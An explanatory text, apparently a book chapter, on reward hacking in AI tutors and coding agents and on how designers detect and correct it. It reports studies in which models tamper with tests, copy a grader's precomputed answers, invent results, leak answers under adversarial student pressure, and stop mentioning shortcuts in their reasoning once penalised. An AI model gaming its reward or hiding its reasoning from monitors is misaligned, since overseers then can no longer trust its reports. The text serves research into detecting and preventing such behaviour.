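A student who goes from 40% to 55% has a gain of $0.15/0.60 = 0.25$. The tutor receives this gain as its reward only if a judge finds that it said nothing false and did not give the student the solution. Otherwise, it receives a penalty.

The new test did not stop leaks by itself, even though the old answer is no use on a new problem. A tutor with 4 billion parameters gave away the solution in 61% of conversations when trained without the judge's two conditions, and in 31% when trained with them. The gains were nearly equal, at 0.23 and 0.25, because the student model improved about as much when it copied a solution as when it worked one out. Leaking no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so the reward from the test did not discourage it. The researchers trained each version only once, and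 a human student might well learn less from copying.

Training also stopped the tutor from setting any independent work, though the trained tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before (21.8% of its moves, up from 9.0%). Independent work helps students over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one.

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a reward with eight parts, including accuracy, leak control and emotional support. They standardised each part before averaging, so that none could dominate just because its scores varied more. An outside model's rating of leak control rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100. Teachers compared the tutors without knowing which was which, but the students were again simulated.

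These projects are typical of the field. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* examined about 88 studies of language-model tutors and found that 87.5% evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 38.6% measured any later outcome for the learner or the task. The Taipei trial by Chung and colleagues measured what real students learned, but it used reinforcement learning to choose the difficulty of their exercises, not to train the chatbot's conversation.

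### Why leak rates are hard to compare

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured leakage in 29% of conversations with the model they started from, while Macina and colleagues reported 93% for the same model. Macina and colleagues used a broader definition that included leaving the student only trivial work, but the judge and the conversations also differed. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) also counts giving away a decisive calculation, or narrowing the problem so much that the student no longer works out the key step. It notes that the same message can be appropriate if the student is entitled to a worked solution. A judge therefore needs to know what help the tutor is allowed to give.

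Leak rates also depend on how hard the student tries to get the answer. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, tested the tutor from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues with two kinds of simulated student. The first was a language model instructed to seek the answer, and the tutor leaked the answer in 17% of conversations. This student was a poor test, because it solved the problem itself in 66% of conversations. The second was a model they had trained to keep pressing for the answer, and the tutor leaked the answer in 83% of conversations.

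Even a reliable check on each message can miss a leak. According to *Leaks by Installments* (2026), students can collect a solution over several sessions without any single reply giving it away. To measure this, designers need to judge everything the tutor has revealed about a problem, including in earlier sessions.

### Hidden software tests

Coding is easier to study than tutoring because a computer can often check the result. Developers commonly reward a coding model when its program passes a set of tests. A model that can read or predict the tests can write a program that returns the expected outputs for those cases and fails on all others. To detect this, developers run the program on a second set of tests that the model cannot access.

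A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may simply contain a bug. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give a rough idea of how often this happens. They rewarded some models for passing all ten tests on a problem, and others for passing at least one test but not all. The second group wrote partly correct programs 59% to 67% of the time. The first group had no incentive to write them but still did so 11% to 15% of the time, so a developer who treated every partly correct program as cheating would have raised many false alarms. Comparing the two rates shows roughly how many of these programs are due to the faulty reward. For a model with rates of 67% and 15%, the share is about $(67 - 15)/67 = 78\%$.

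Hidden tests can't detect cheating that produces correct results. In Thaman (2026), *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models carry out longer tasks such as analysing logs, and the grader recalculates the results where the models can't interfere. In one run, this exposed invented performance figures for a machine-learning model and an empty file submitted in its place. In another run, the model found the grader's precomputed answers and copied them. The results were correct, and the benchmark detected the copying only because it also logged which files each model read.

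Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The share was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1-Zero but relied less on reinforcement learning. The two models' later training differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Closing off the shortcuts, for example by removing access to the grader's files, cut exploits by 88% without reducing the number of tasks solved.

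Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, all borderline. He found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs, but with a sample that small, up to about 6% of all unflagged runs could still contain exploits. Since most runs were unflagged, the benchmark could have missed about as many exploits as it found.

### Tasks with no honest solution

Designers can also give a model a task it can't complete honestly, such as a coding task whose tests contradict the instructions. Any program that passes must have exploited the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses this method for coding models.

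False alarms should be rare if the task really is impossible. But the task's author can accidentally leave an honest way to pass, so developers should read some of the passing programs.

Yan and Hewitt created a similar conflict during training by asking models to stay within a word limit but rewarding them only for exceeding it. By the end, the models exceeded the limit in every response, while models rewarded for obeying it never did. This shows that a reward can completely override an instruction, but not how often models break instructions when training doesn't reward them for it.

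Impossible tasks also can't show how often a model cheats when an honest solution is available. That rate may be related to the rate on impossible tasks, though. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

Designers of a tutor could use the same idea by including simulated students who never learn. If the tutor's reward from these students still rises during training, the increase must come from something other than learning, such as easier questions.

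### A trusted reward beside the flawed one

Researchers can measure reward hacking most directly when they can calculate both the proxy reward and the true reward. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task for this purpose in *Countdown-Code*. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It writes its solution in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the solution is correct for the original numbers and target. The researchers count a run as reward hacking if the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

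This definition gives practically no false alarms, but the comparison misses a model that tampers with the test and also solves the problem, since both rewards are then 1.

When the researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. They then added a common preliminary step, training models to imitate a stronger model's solutions. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these 15,599 solutions had passed by cheating. After this step, several models that had not hacked before learned to do so during reinforcement learning. One hacked in over 96% of its final attempts, although another stayed close to zero. Filtering by the proxy reward had left cheating solutions in the data, and reinforcement learning on that reward then made cheating more common.

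For most tasks, the true reward is impractical to calculate every time, or nobody knows how to calculate it, so researchers have to rely on less exact signs of reward hacking. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six automatic detectors for games, simulated robots and similar environments. One detector raises an alarm when the correlation between the proxy and a better measure falls sharply, and another looks for unusual sequences of actions. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, about 22% of the alarms were false, and the detectors missed about 18% of the hacking.

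### Altered inputs

A reward shouldn't change when only an irrelevant detail changes. Designers can test this without training a policy. For example, if a language model judges a German tutor's explanations, designers can change the student's name, swap the order of two explanations or add a sentence that gives no information, then check whether the scores change.

This test can detect a bias that a single score would not show. Yan and Hewitt trained models to prefer answers labelled as coming from Google's Gemini over those labelled as coming from Anthropic's Claude, even though people had rated the answers equally good. Swapping the labels would reveal this preference.

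Some alterations meant to leave quality unchanged do affect it, which produces false alarms. A longer explanation, for instance, may score higher because the added sentence contains a useful example. Judges can also give different scores to identical text, so designers should first score the unaltered version several times. If those scores vary by half a point, a change of 0.2 points after an alteration is little evidence that the alteration affected the score.

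Designers can also alter answers in ways that should lower the score. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5 and random strings of text an average of −3.4. The researchers then used the reward model's scores to train language models to find nonsense that it rated highly. In two versions of the experiment, this nonsense scored an average of 33.6 and 43.8, and it beat GPT-5's answer to the same question 97.6% and 100% of the time. The random strings had not revealed this flaw.

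### Models that read transcripts

Developers can also ask a language model to read a transcript and judge whether it contains reward hacking. This can work without hidden tests or a trusted reward, and it can detect kinds of cheating that nobody anticipated.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets, with 92,761 rows in total, covering behaviour from padded answers to tampering with a grader. They tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six of the datasets. The best had an AUROC of 0.962, meaning it rated a randomly chosen example of reward hacking as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 96% of the time.

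False alarm rates varied much more between detectors. With the threshold at 50 out of 100, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of clean examples and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. Even the lower rate can be a problem when hacking is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain hacking, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 2.2% of the 9,900 clean transcripts. Then 218 of its 308 alarms, or about 71%, are false.

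The four strongest detectors tested on all six datasets were also 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on longer transcripts in which a model used tools over several turns. The datasets differed in other ways too, so length and tool use may not be the cause. But developers who want to monitor models doing this kind of work shouldn't rely on a detector's overall score.

Some monitors read only a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, models gave an explicit rationale in their reasoning for 72% of exploits. By contrast, after Yan and Hewitt trained models on faulty rewards, the models hacked in 87% of responses on average, but a monitor flagged only 18% of the hacking responses. The models mostly wrote about the task as the prompt described it while their answers followed the reward, although nobody had trained them to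 hide anything. When the researchers trained models with a description of the reward in the prompt, the models discussed the reward more openly, and monitorability scores improved by 24 or 42 points, depending on the measure.

### When a test becomes a training signal

Developers with a good detector may want to lower the reward whenever it finds hacking. This discourages the hacking it can find, but any hacking it misses still earns the full reward.

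Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task. It solves 20 honestly, fails 60 honestly and hacks the other 20. The detector catches 15 of the hacks and misses 5. If detected hacks are penalized, 25 attempts still earn the full reward: the 20 honest solutions and the 5 undetected hacks. Training makes both more common. Undetected hacking may eventually replace honest work if it succeeds more reliably. The unchanged detector would then report almost no hacking, and its original 75% detection rate would no longer apply.

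The same applies to the other tests. Hidden software tests stop being a held-out measure once their results affect the reward, because training then favours any program that passes them, including incorrect ones. A model trained on impossible tasks may learn to be honest only on tasks of that kind. A trusted reward is safe to train on only if it captures the goal, as it does in the number game of Khalifa and colleagues. Developers of tutors face this problem when they use a judge to penalise leaks. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured leaks with a different judge from the one used in training, as did Macina and colleagues, but two language models may still overlook the same leaks.

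Penalties can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Yan and Hewitt cite several earlier studies, including one by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which training a model against a monitor could make its reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a similar case, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during one training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the penalty was working well. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

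## Correcting a reward and monitoring it in use

Suppose the German tutor's students do worse on the held-out test than students who used a textbook. The cause may be the reward, the student model, the optimiser or the test itself. Each needs a different repair, so designers should find the cause before they rewrite the reward.

### Finding the fault

Three comparisons, made in this order, separate the four possible causes.

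1. **Inside the simulator, does any other policy earn a higher proxy reward than the tutor?** If so, the optimiser has failed. This separates the optimiser from the other three causes, because the tutor has fallen short on the very reward and student model it trained with. The remedy is longer training or a better algorithm.
2. **Do real students produce the proxy reward that the simulator predicted?** If it is much lower, the student model is at fault. This separates the student model from the reward and the test, since neither of those predicts how students respond. The remedy is to refit the model to lessons taught by the new tutor, then retrain the tutor.
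3. **Do students who clearly know more German score higher on the held-out test?** If not, the test is at fault and needs better items. If they do, and the test covers the goal statement, the reward is the remaining suspect.

For example, suppose the simulator predicted that students would answer 85% of questions correctly with the tutor and at most 80% with any other policy. Real students then answer 84% correctly in lessons but score 36% on the later test, compared with 45% for the textbook group. Second-year students score 80% on the same test. These results suggest that the reward is at fault. If the real students had answered only 70% correctly in lessons, the designers would have checked the student model first.

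The second comparison needs extra care when the reward is an estimate, such as the number of words the student has probably learned, because the same faulty model would score both the simulated and the real lessons. Designers should compare the model's predictions with what students can answer without help.

Several faults can occur together, so designers should repeat the comparisons after each repair.

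### Changing the measured quantity or its weights

The most direct way to correct a reward is to measure something closer to the goal. MATHia, a mathematics program formerly called Cognitive Tutor, changed how hints affect its estimate of what a student knows, as Levin, Baker and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*. In 2005, asking for any hint before trying a step counted as a wrong answer. By 2021, only asking for the last hint, which gives the answer, counted this way. A correct answer after the first hint now counts like an unaided one, and a correct answer after a middle hint leaves the estimate unchanged.

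Suppose a student with an estimate of 0.40 reads the first hint and then answers correctly. With the knowledge-tracing numbers used earlier, the old rule would lower her estimate to 0.26, while the new one would raise it to 0.80. The new rule no longer penalises sensible use of a hint, but it may overrate a student who couldn't have started without one. Levin and colleagues describe the change as background to a study of something else, so their account isn't evidence that students learned more.

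Changing the weights in a reward can change the tutor's behaviour abruptly. The three-action tutor earned 1.0 for giving the answer and 0.7 for setting an exercise, and the exercise produced a learning gain of 0.10. Suppose the designers add the learning gain to the reward with weight $w$. An exercise then earns $0.7 + 0.10w$, while giving the answer still earns 1.0. A tutor that maximises this reward always gives the answer if $w$ is below 3 and always sets exercises if $w$ is above 3. Designers who raised $w$ from 1 to 2.9 would see no change in behaviour and might wrongly conclude that the new term was useless.

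The main drawback of this remedy is the extra measurement, since someone has to test the students a week later. The new reward may also have shortcuts, so it needs the same checks as the old one.

### Hard constraints on actions

Designers can also forbid an action instead of making it less rewarding. In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi took further the constraints they had tried in SmartTutor. The tutor may teach a concept only when the student's estimated mastery of every prerequisite is at least 0.7:

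$$A(s) = \{\,v : K(u) \ge 0.7 \text{ for every prerequisite } u \text{ of } v\,\}$$

Here $K(u)$ is the estimated mastery of concept $u$. A *mask* sets the probability of choosing any other concept to zero, so the tutor cannot learn to break the rule.

The mask controls only the order of concepts. For three other problems (too little progress, undemanding work, and engagement without learning), the method sets budgets. Training maximises

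$$J(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(C_i(\pi) - d_i\big),$$

where $J$ is total engagement, $C_i$ is the amount of problem $i$ and $d_i$ is its budget. The price $\lambda_i$ rises while the tutor is over budget, so the designers don't have to guess a fixed penalty.

Olukola and Rahimi argue that constraints should apply during training rather than afterwards. In their simplest test, the tutor received a reward of 1 for an action that engaged the student without teaching and 0.6 for one that taught. The unconstrained tutor nearly always chose the action that didn't teach. Blocking that action after training reduced its return to almost zero because it had not learned to teach, while a tutor trained with the constraint earned 0.6. A filter that switched to the teaching action would also have earned 0.6, so the result depends on what the filter does after blocking an action. In a longer simulation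 with five concepts, the constrained tutor still chose the useless action 30% of the time, compared with 93% for the unconstrained one.

They then built simulations from the logs of two mathematics platforms, Junyi Academy in Taiwan and a Chinese platform whose dataset is called XES3G5M. Constrained training raised the average gain in estimated mastery by 18.3% in the Junyi simulation and 54.0% in the XES3G5M simulation, while engagement fell by 3.1% and 7.0%, respectively.

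These gains were measured on simulated students, and a log doesn't record how a real student would have responded to lessons she never had. The tutor met all three budgets in none of its ten training runs on Junyi Academy and in only two of ten on XES3G5M. The unconstrained tutor's results on XES3G5M also match those from an earlier, purely synthetic course in every number reported for both, which suggests that the student data had little influence on the simulation.

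In a 25-concept simulation, adding a reward for mastery gains had no effect at any weight from 0.05 to 5. Olukola and Rahimi explain that mastery rose too slowly for the extra reward to register at each step. This is a reason to check the size of a new reward term, but it doesn't show that penalties fail in general, because a penalty for giving the answer would register every time the tutor did so.

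A mask works well only if its prerequisites and mastery estimates are accurate. If the estimate for a slow learner is too low, the mask blocks material she could manage. Olukola and Rahimi add that slower learners get a narrower choice of lessons for longer, even when the estimates are right. Random errors in the estimates barely affected their tutor's return, but real errors are often systematic. Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that with constraints, the problem shifts from specifying the reward to specifying the constraints.

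### Staying close to a base policy

When designers can't repair the reward, they can limit how far the tutor moves from a policy they already trust. Laidlaw and colleagues turn their bound on true reward, described earlier, into a training objective:

$$\text{maximise} \quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

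Here $\mu$ is a policy's *occupancy measure*, made up of the visit counts described earlier, and the other symbols mean the same as in the bound. The penalty needs to be stronger when the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward is weaker.

For the three-action tutor, $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ is 0.177 and $r$ is 0.48, so $\lambda$ is 0.155. The best policy under this objective sets an exercise about 80% of the time and gives the answer about 20% of the time. Its learning gain is 0.080, compared with 0.065 for the base policy and 0 for a tutor trained on the proxy alone. With half the penalty, the tutor gives the answer 40% of the time and the learning gain falls to 0.060. Overestimating $r$ makes the penalty too small, so it can leave the tutor worse than the base policy.

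Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the probabilities of actions instead. Over a long course, small changes in action can lead to very different states. A new tutor that skips an extra one in twenty reviews looks almost the same as the old one on any given day, but after a year its students may have forgotten many more words. Laidlaw and colleagues found this problem in the insulin simulator, where slightly smaller doses took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

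The table shows median true rewards from their experiments, where higher is better. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
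| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

For traffic and insulin, the occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11%. The base policy there was poor, and staying near it ruled out most of the possible improvement. A tutor penalized for departing from a textbook that never reviews old words has the same problem, because the penalty for an action that the base policy never takes is infinite.

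The method also has practical drawbacks. Designers can't calculate the occupancy penalty directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second neural network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. They report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer without access to the true reward would need a held-out measure to choose the strength.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

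Another remedy is to trust the reward less where there is evidence that it may be wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}.$$

The value $\mu$ is the average estimate from several copies of the value model, $\sigma_m$ measures disagreement among those copies, and $\sigma_h$ measures disagreement among people who rate the action. The remaining symbols are weights.

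Suppose $\lambda = 5$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. Setting an exercise has a value of 0.7, with a disagreement of 0.05 among the copies and 0.05 among teachers, so it scores $0.7/1.25 = 0.56$. Giving the answer has a value of 1.0, with a disagreement of 0.1 among the copies and 0.4 among teachers, so it scores $1.0/2.25 = 0.44$. The tutor therefore sets the exercise. If the teachers had all overrated giving the answer by the same amount, $\sigma_h$ would be zero for that action, which would then score 0.80, and the tutor would give the answer.

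Singha tested the method in grids with trap squares that gave a high proxy reward but harmed the true goal. In the largest grid, it reduced visits to the traps by 93.6%. In a smaller grid, estimating both kinds of disagreement without discounting for them only reduced average trap visits from 16.2 to 13.5, while the full method reduced them to about zero.

Singha used three simulated raters and designed one of them to give erratic scores at the traps. The experiment shows that the method works when raters disagree at the traps, but not that real people would disagree there. In the largest grid, the agent's average proxy reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Some of that fall is intended, but an agent that did nothing would also avoid the traps. In the smaller grid, the agent's true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but remained negative.

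The formula also raises the scores of uncertain actions when their values are negative, a case Singha's proofs exclude. If the two values in the example were −0.7 and −1.0, the scores would be −0.56 and −0.44, and the tutor would prefer the worse and less certain action. Even with positive values, the method discourages good new ways of teaching, because raters and models are likely to disagree about anything unfamiliar.

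### Stopping early

If the true reward rises before it falls, designers can save copies of the tutor at several points in training and keep the copy that does best on a held-out measure. In the three-action example, the learning gain peaks at 0.078 with three candidates and falls to 0.060 with ten, so designers would stop at three.

This requires good measurements but not a better reward. Suppose each student attempts one test problem and about half succeed. Detecting the difference between 0.078 and 0.060 with 80% power then requires about 12,000 students per version. If the goal is what students know after three months, each round of testing also takes three months. Designers can compare the versions in simulation first, but then the choice depends on the student model.

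Stopping early fails if learning falls from the start, because the base policy is then the best version. It can also fail if learning collapses suddenly between two saved versions. As with any audit test, designers need fresh test items to judge the version they choose.

### Students who game the tutor

A reward can also stop working after release because students change how they use the tutor. Some students exploit a tutor's feedback or help to get through exercises without thinking about the material, which researchers call *gaming the system*. They may enter 1, 2, 3 and so on until the tutor accepts a number, or quickly request hints until the last one gives the answer.

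*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) reported on 70 middle-school students learning about scatterplots. Observers saw students gaming the tutor only 3% of the time, but 24% of the students did it at least once. Students who gamed more tended to score lower on the final test (a correlation of −0.38). Chatting took up 11% of the time and was more weakly correlated with test scores (−0.19).

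Frequent gamers also knew less at the start. The eight students who gamed most scored 44% on the final test, compared with 68% for 24 students who had similarly low initial scores but were never seen gaming. With only eight students in the first group, chance could explain this difference (p = 0.10), and frustration or weak study habits could have caused both the gaming and the low scores.

Gaming makes the reward inaccurate when the tutor counts a copied answer as evidence of knowledge. A tutor rewarded for estimated mastery then gets the highest reward from exercises that students can game, as it does from exercises that are easy to guess, and further training makes it set more gameable exercises. MATHia partly prevents this by counting a request for the last hint as a wrong answer, but students can still guess.

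In *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) added simulated gaming to the real data used to train student models. Careless wrong answers reduced the models' accuracy at predicting real answers by an average of 15.2%. Hint abuse reduced it by only 1.8%, and systematic guessing had almost no effect. Small effects can still hide a problem, because a model can learn to treat gaming as normal learning. Liu and colleagues warn that the tutor may then give students who abuse hints material that is too hard for them.

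Designers can look for gaming with a *detector*, a classifier trained on examples that researchers label by watching classes or reading short stretches of the log. It uses features such as several quick errors in a row. In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues measured how often a detector could tell a student who gamed and learned little from one who didn't game. A detector trained on one group of students succeeded 85% of the time with that group and 76% with a later one. But a detector that scored 92% on a scatterplot lesson scored only 55% on a geometry lesson, where guessing would give 50%.

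Detectors can also go out of date. Levin and colleagues trained several on logs from 2005 and tested them on logs from 2021. A decision tree, an older type of classifier, kept its accuracy, but newer algorithms that had done better within each period transferred poorly. *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system…* reports that, in another setting, a previously validated detector flagged behaviour that was associated with *more* learning for many students. Designers therefore need to check whether the students a detector flags do worse on an unaided test.

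Punishing detected gaming gives students a reason to look for ways around the detector. Baker and colleagues had already seen students teach each other new ways to game the system. Changing the software may work better. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which interface features accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, over five times as much as student traits did. MATHia now makes students wait a few seconds between hints, which gives them time to think and delays their reaching the answer.

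### Monitoring after release

Students in ordinary use may behave differently from those in a trial. In *Gaming the System*, Baker recalls a colleague whose students stopped gaming in the laboratory when she told them to. In classrooms, students typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away. The 2026 paper *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* similarly notes that researchers studying language-model tutors usually recruit motivated volunteers, while many real students want answers before a deadline.

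Designers should keep measuring the proxy alongside a second measure that would reveal if the proxy fails. A gap between the two is often normal, so they should watch for changes in its size.

| Measures to compare | What a widening gap may mean |
|---|---|
| Correct answers with and without hints | Students depend on help |
| Scores on practised and new items | Students memorise particular exercises |
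| Estimated mastery and recall some weeks later | The model overrates students, or they forget |
| Predicted and actual proxy reward | Students have changed, or found a shortcut |
| Correct answers and gains in estimated mastery | The tutor sets work that teaches little |

Olukola and Rahimi calculated the last of these from logs. On Junyi Academy, 26.5% of the interactions they analysed were correct answers with no rise in the platform's assessment of mastery. On XES3G5M, the figure was 3.1%. They present these figures as evidence that students using real systems can be engaged without learning.

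The rate is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure harm. A student may need several correct answers before the platform raises her level, and each one may help. Review can also prevent forgetting without raising mastery. The two platforms aren't comparable, because Junyi Academy supplied its own mastery assessments, while for XES3G5M the researchers estimated mastery from correct answers, so almost every correct answer raised the estimate. A rise from 26% to 35% on one platform after an update would be worth investigating, but the difference between 26.5% and 3.1% is little evidence of which platform teaches better.

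Designers also need to renew test items, and how often depends more on how the items have been used than on how old they are. Designers can retire an item once it has influenced a decision about the tutor or appeared in the exercises. Each month, they can mix some new items with the old ones. If students who use the new tutor improve on the old items but not on equally hard new ones, the old items have probably leaked or become targets, and the designers should replace all the old items. To check that the new and old items are equally hard, they can give both sets to students who have never used the tutor.

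Some failures justify blocking an update before any student sees it. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) sets four conditions for releasing a programming tutor. After every change, automatic tests check that the tutor doesn't reveal solutions to simulated students who press for them and that nobody can pass an exam by manipulating the grader. These tests are known to miss some revealed solutions, such as those written in plain prose or in another programming language. The other two conditions are more expensive to check because they need a live language model. One is that the tutor still helps students who ask honestly, which matters because a tutor that refused everyone would never reveal a solution.

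To detect slower harms, designers can keep a random 10% of students on the old tutor, which gives a fair comparison even when scores change over the school year. If 20,000 students take an unaided test each week, including 2,000 on the old tutor, the standard error of the difference is about 0.024 standard deviations. Designers then have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 0.07 standard deviations in any one week.

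Designers should set the rule for going back to the old tutor (a *rollback*) before release, when nobody has a result to defend. They could, for example, roll back when the new tutor's students score significantly lower on the unaided test, even if their practice scores have risen. With weekly checks at the usual 5% level, a harmless tutor would trigger this rule by chance about 1.3 times a year. Requiring significantly lower scores two weeks in a row, with different students each week, reduces that to about 0.03 times a year, but leaves students with a harmful tutor for at least another week.

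Mastery estimates from the faulty period may still be wrong after designers restore the old policy, so students may need a short unaided test before the old tutor can choose suitable work. Designers should also label the lessons from that period in the log. Otherwise, the next tutor may train on copied answers as if they were evidence of learning.
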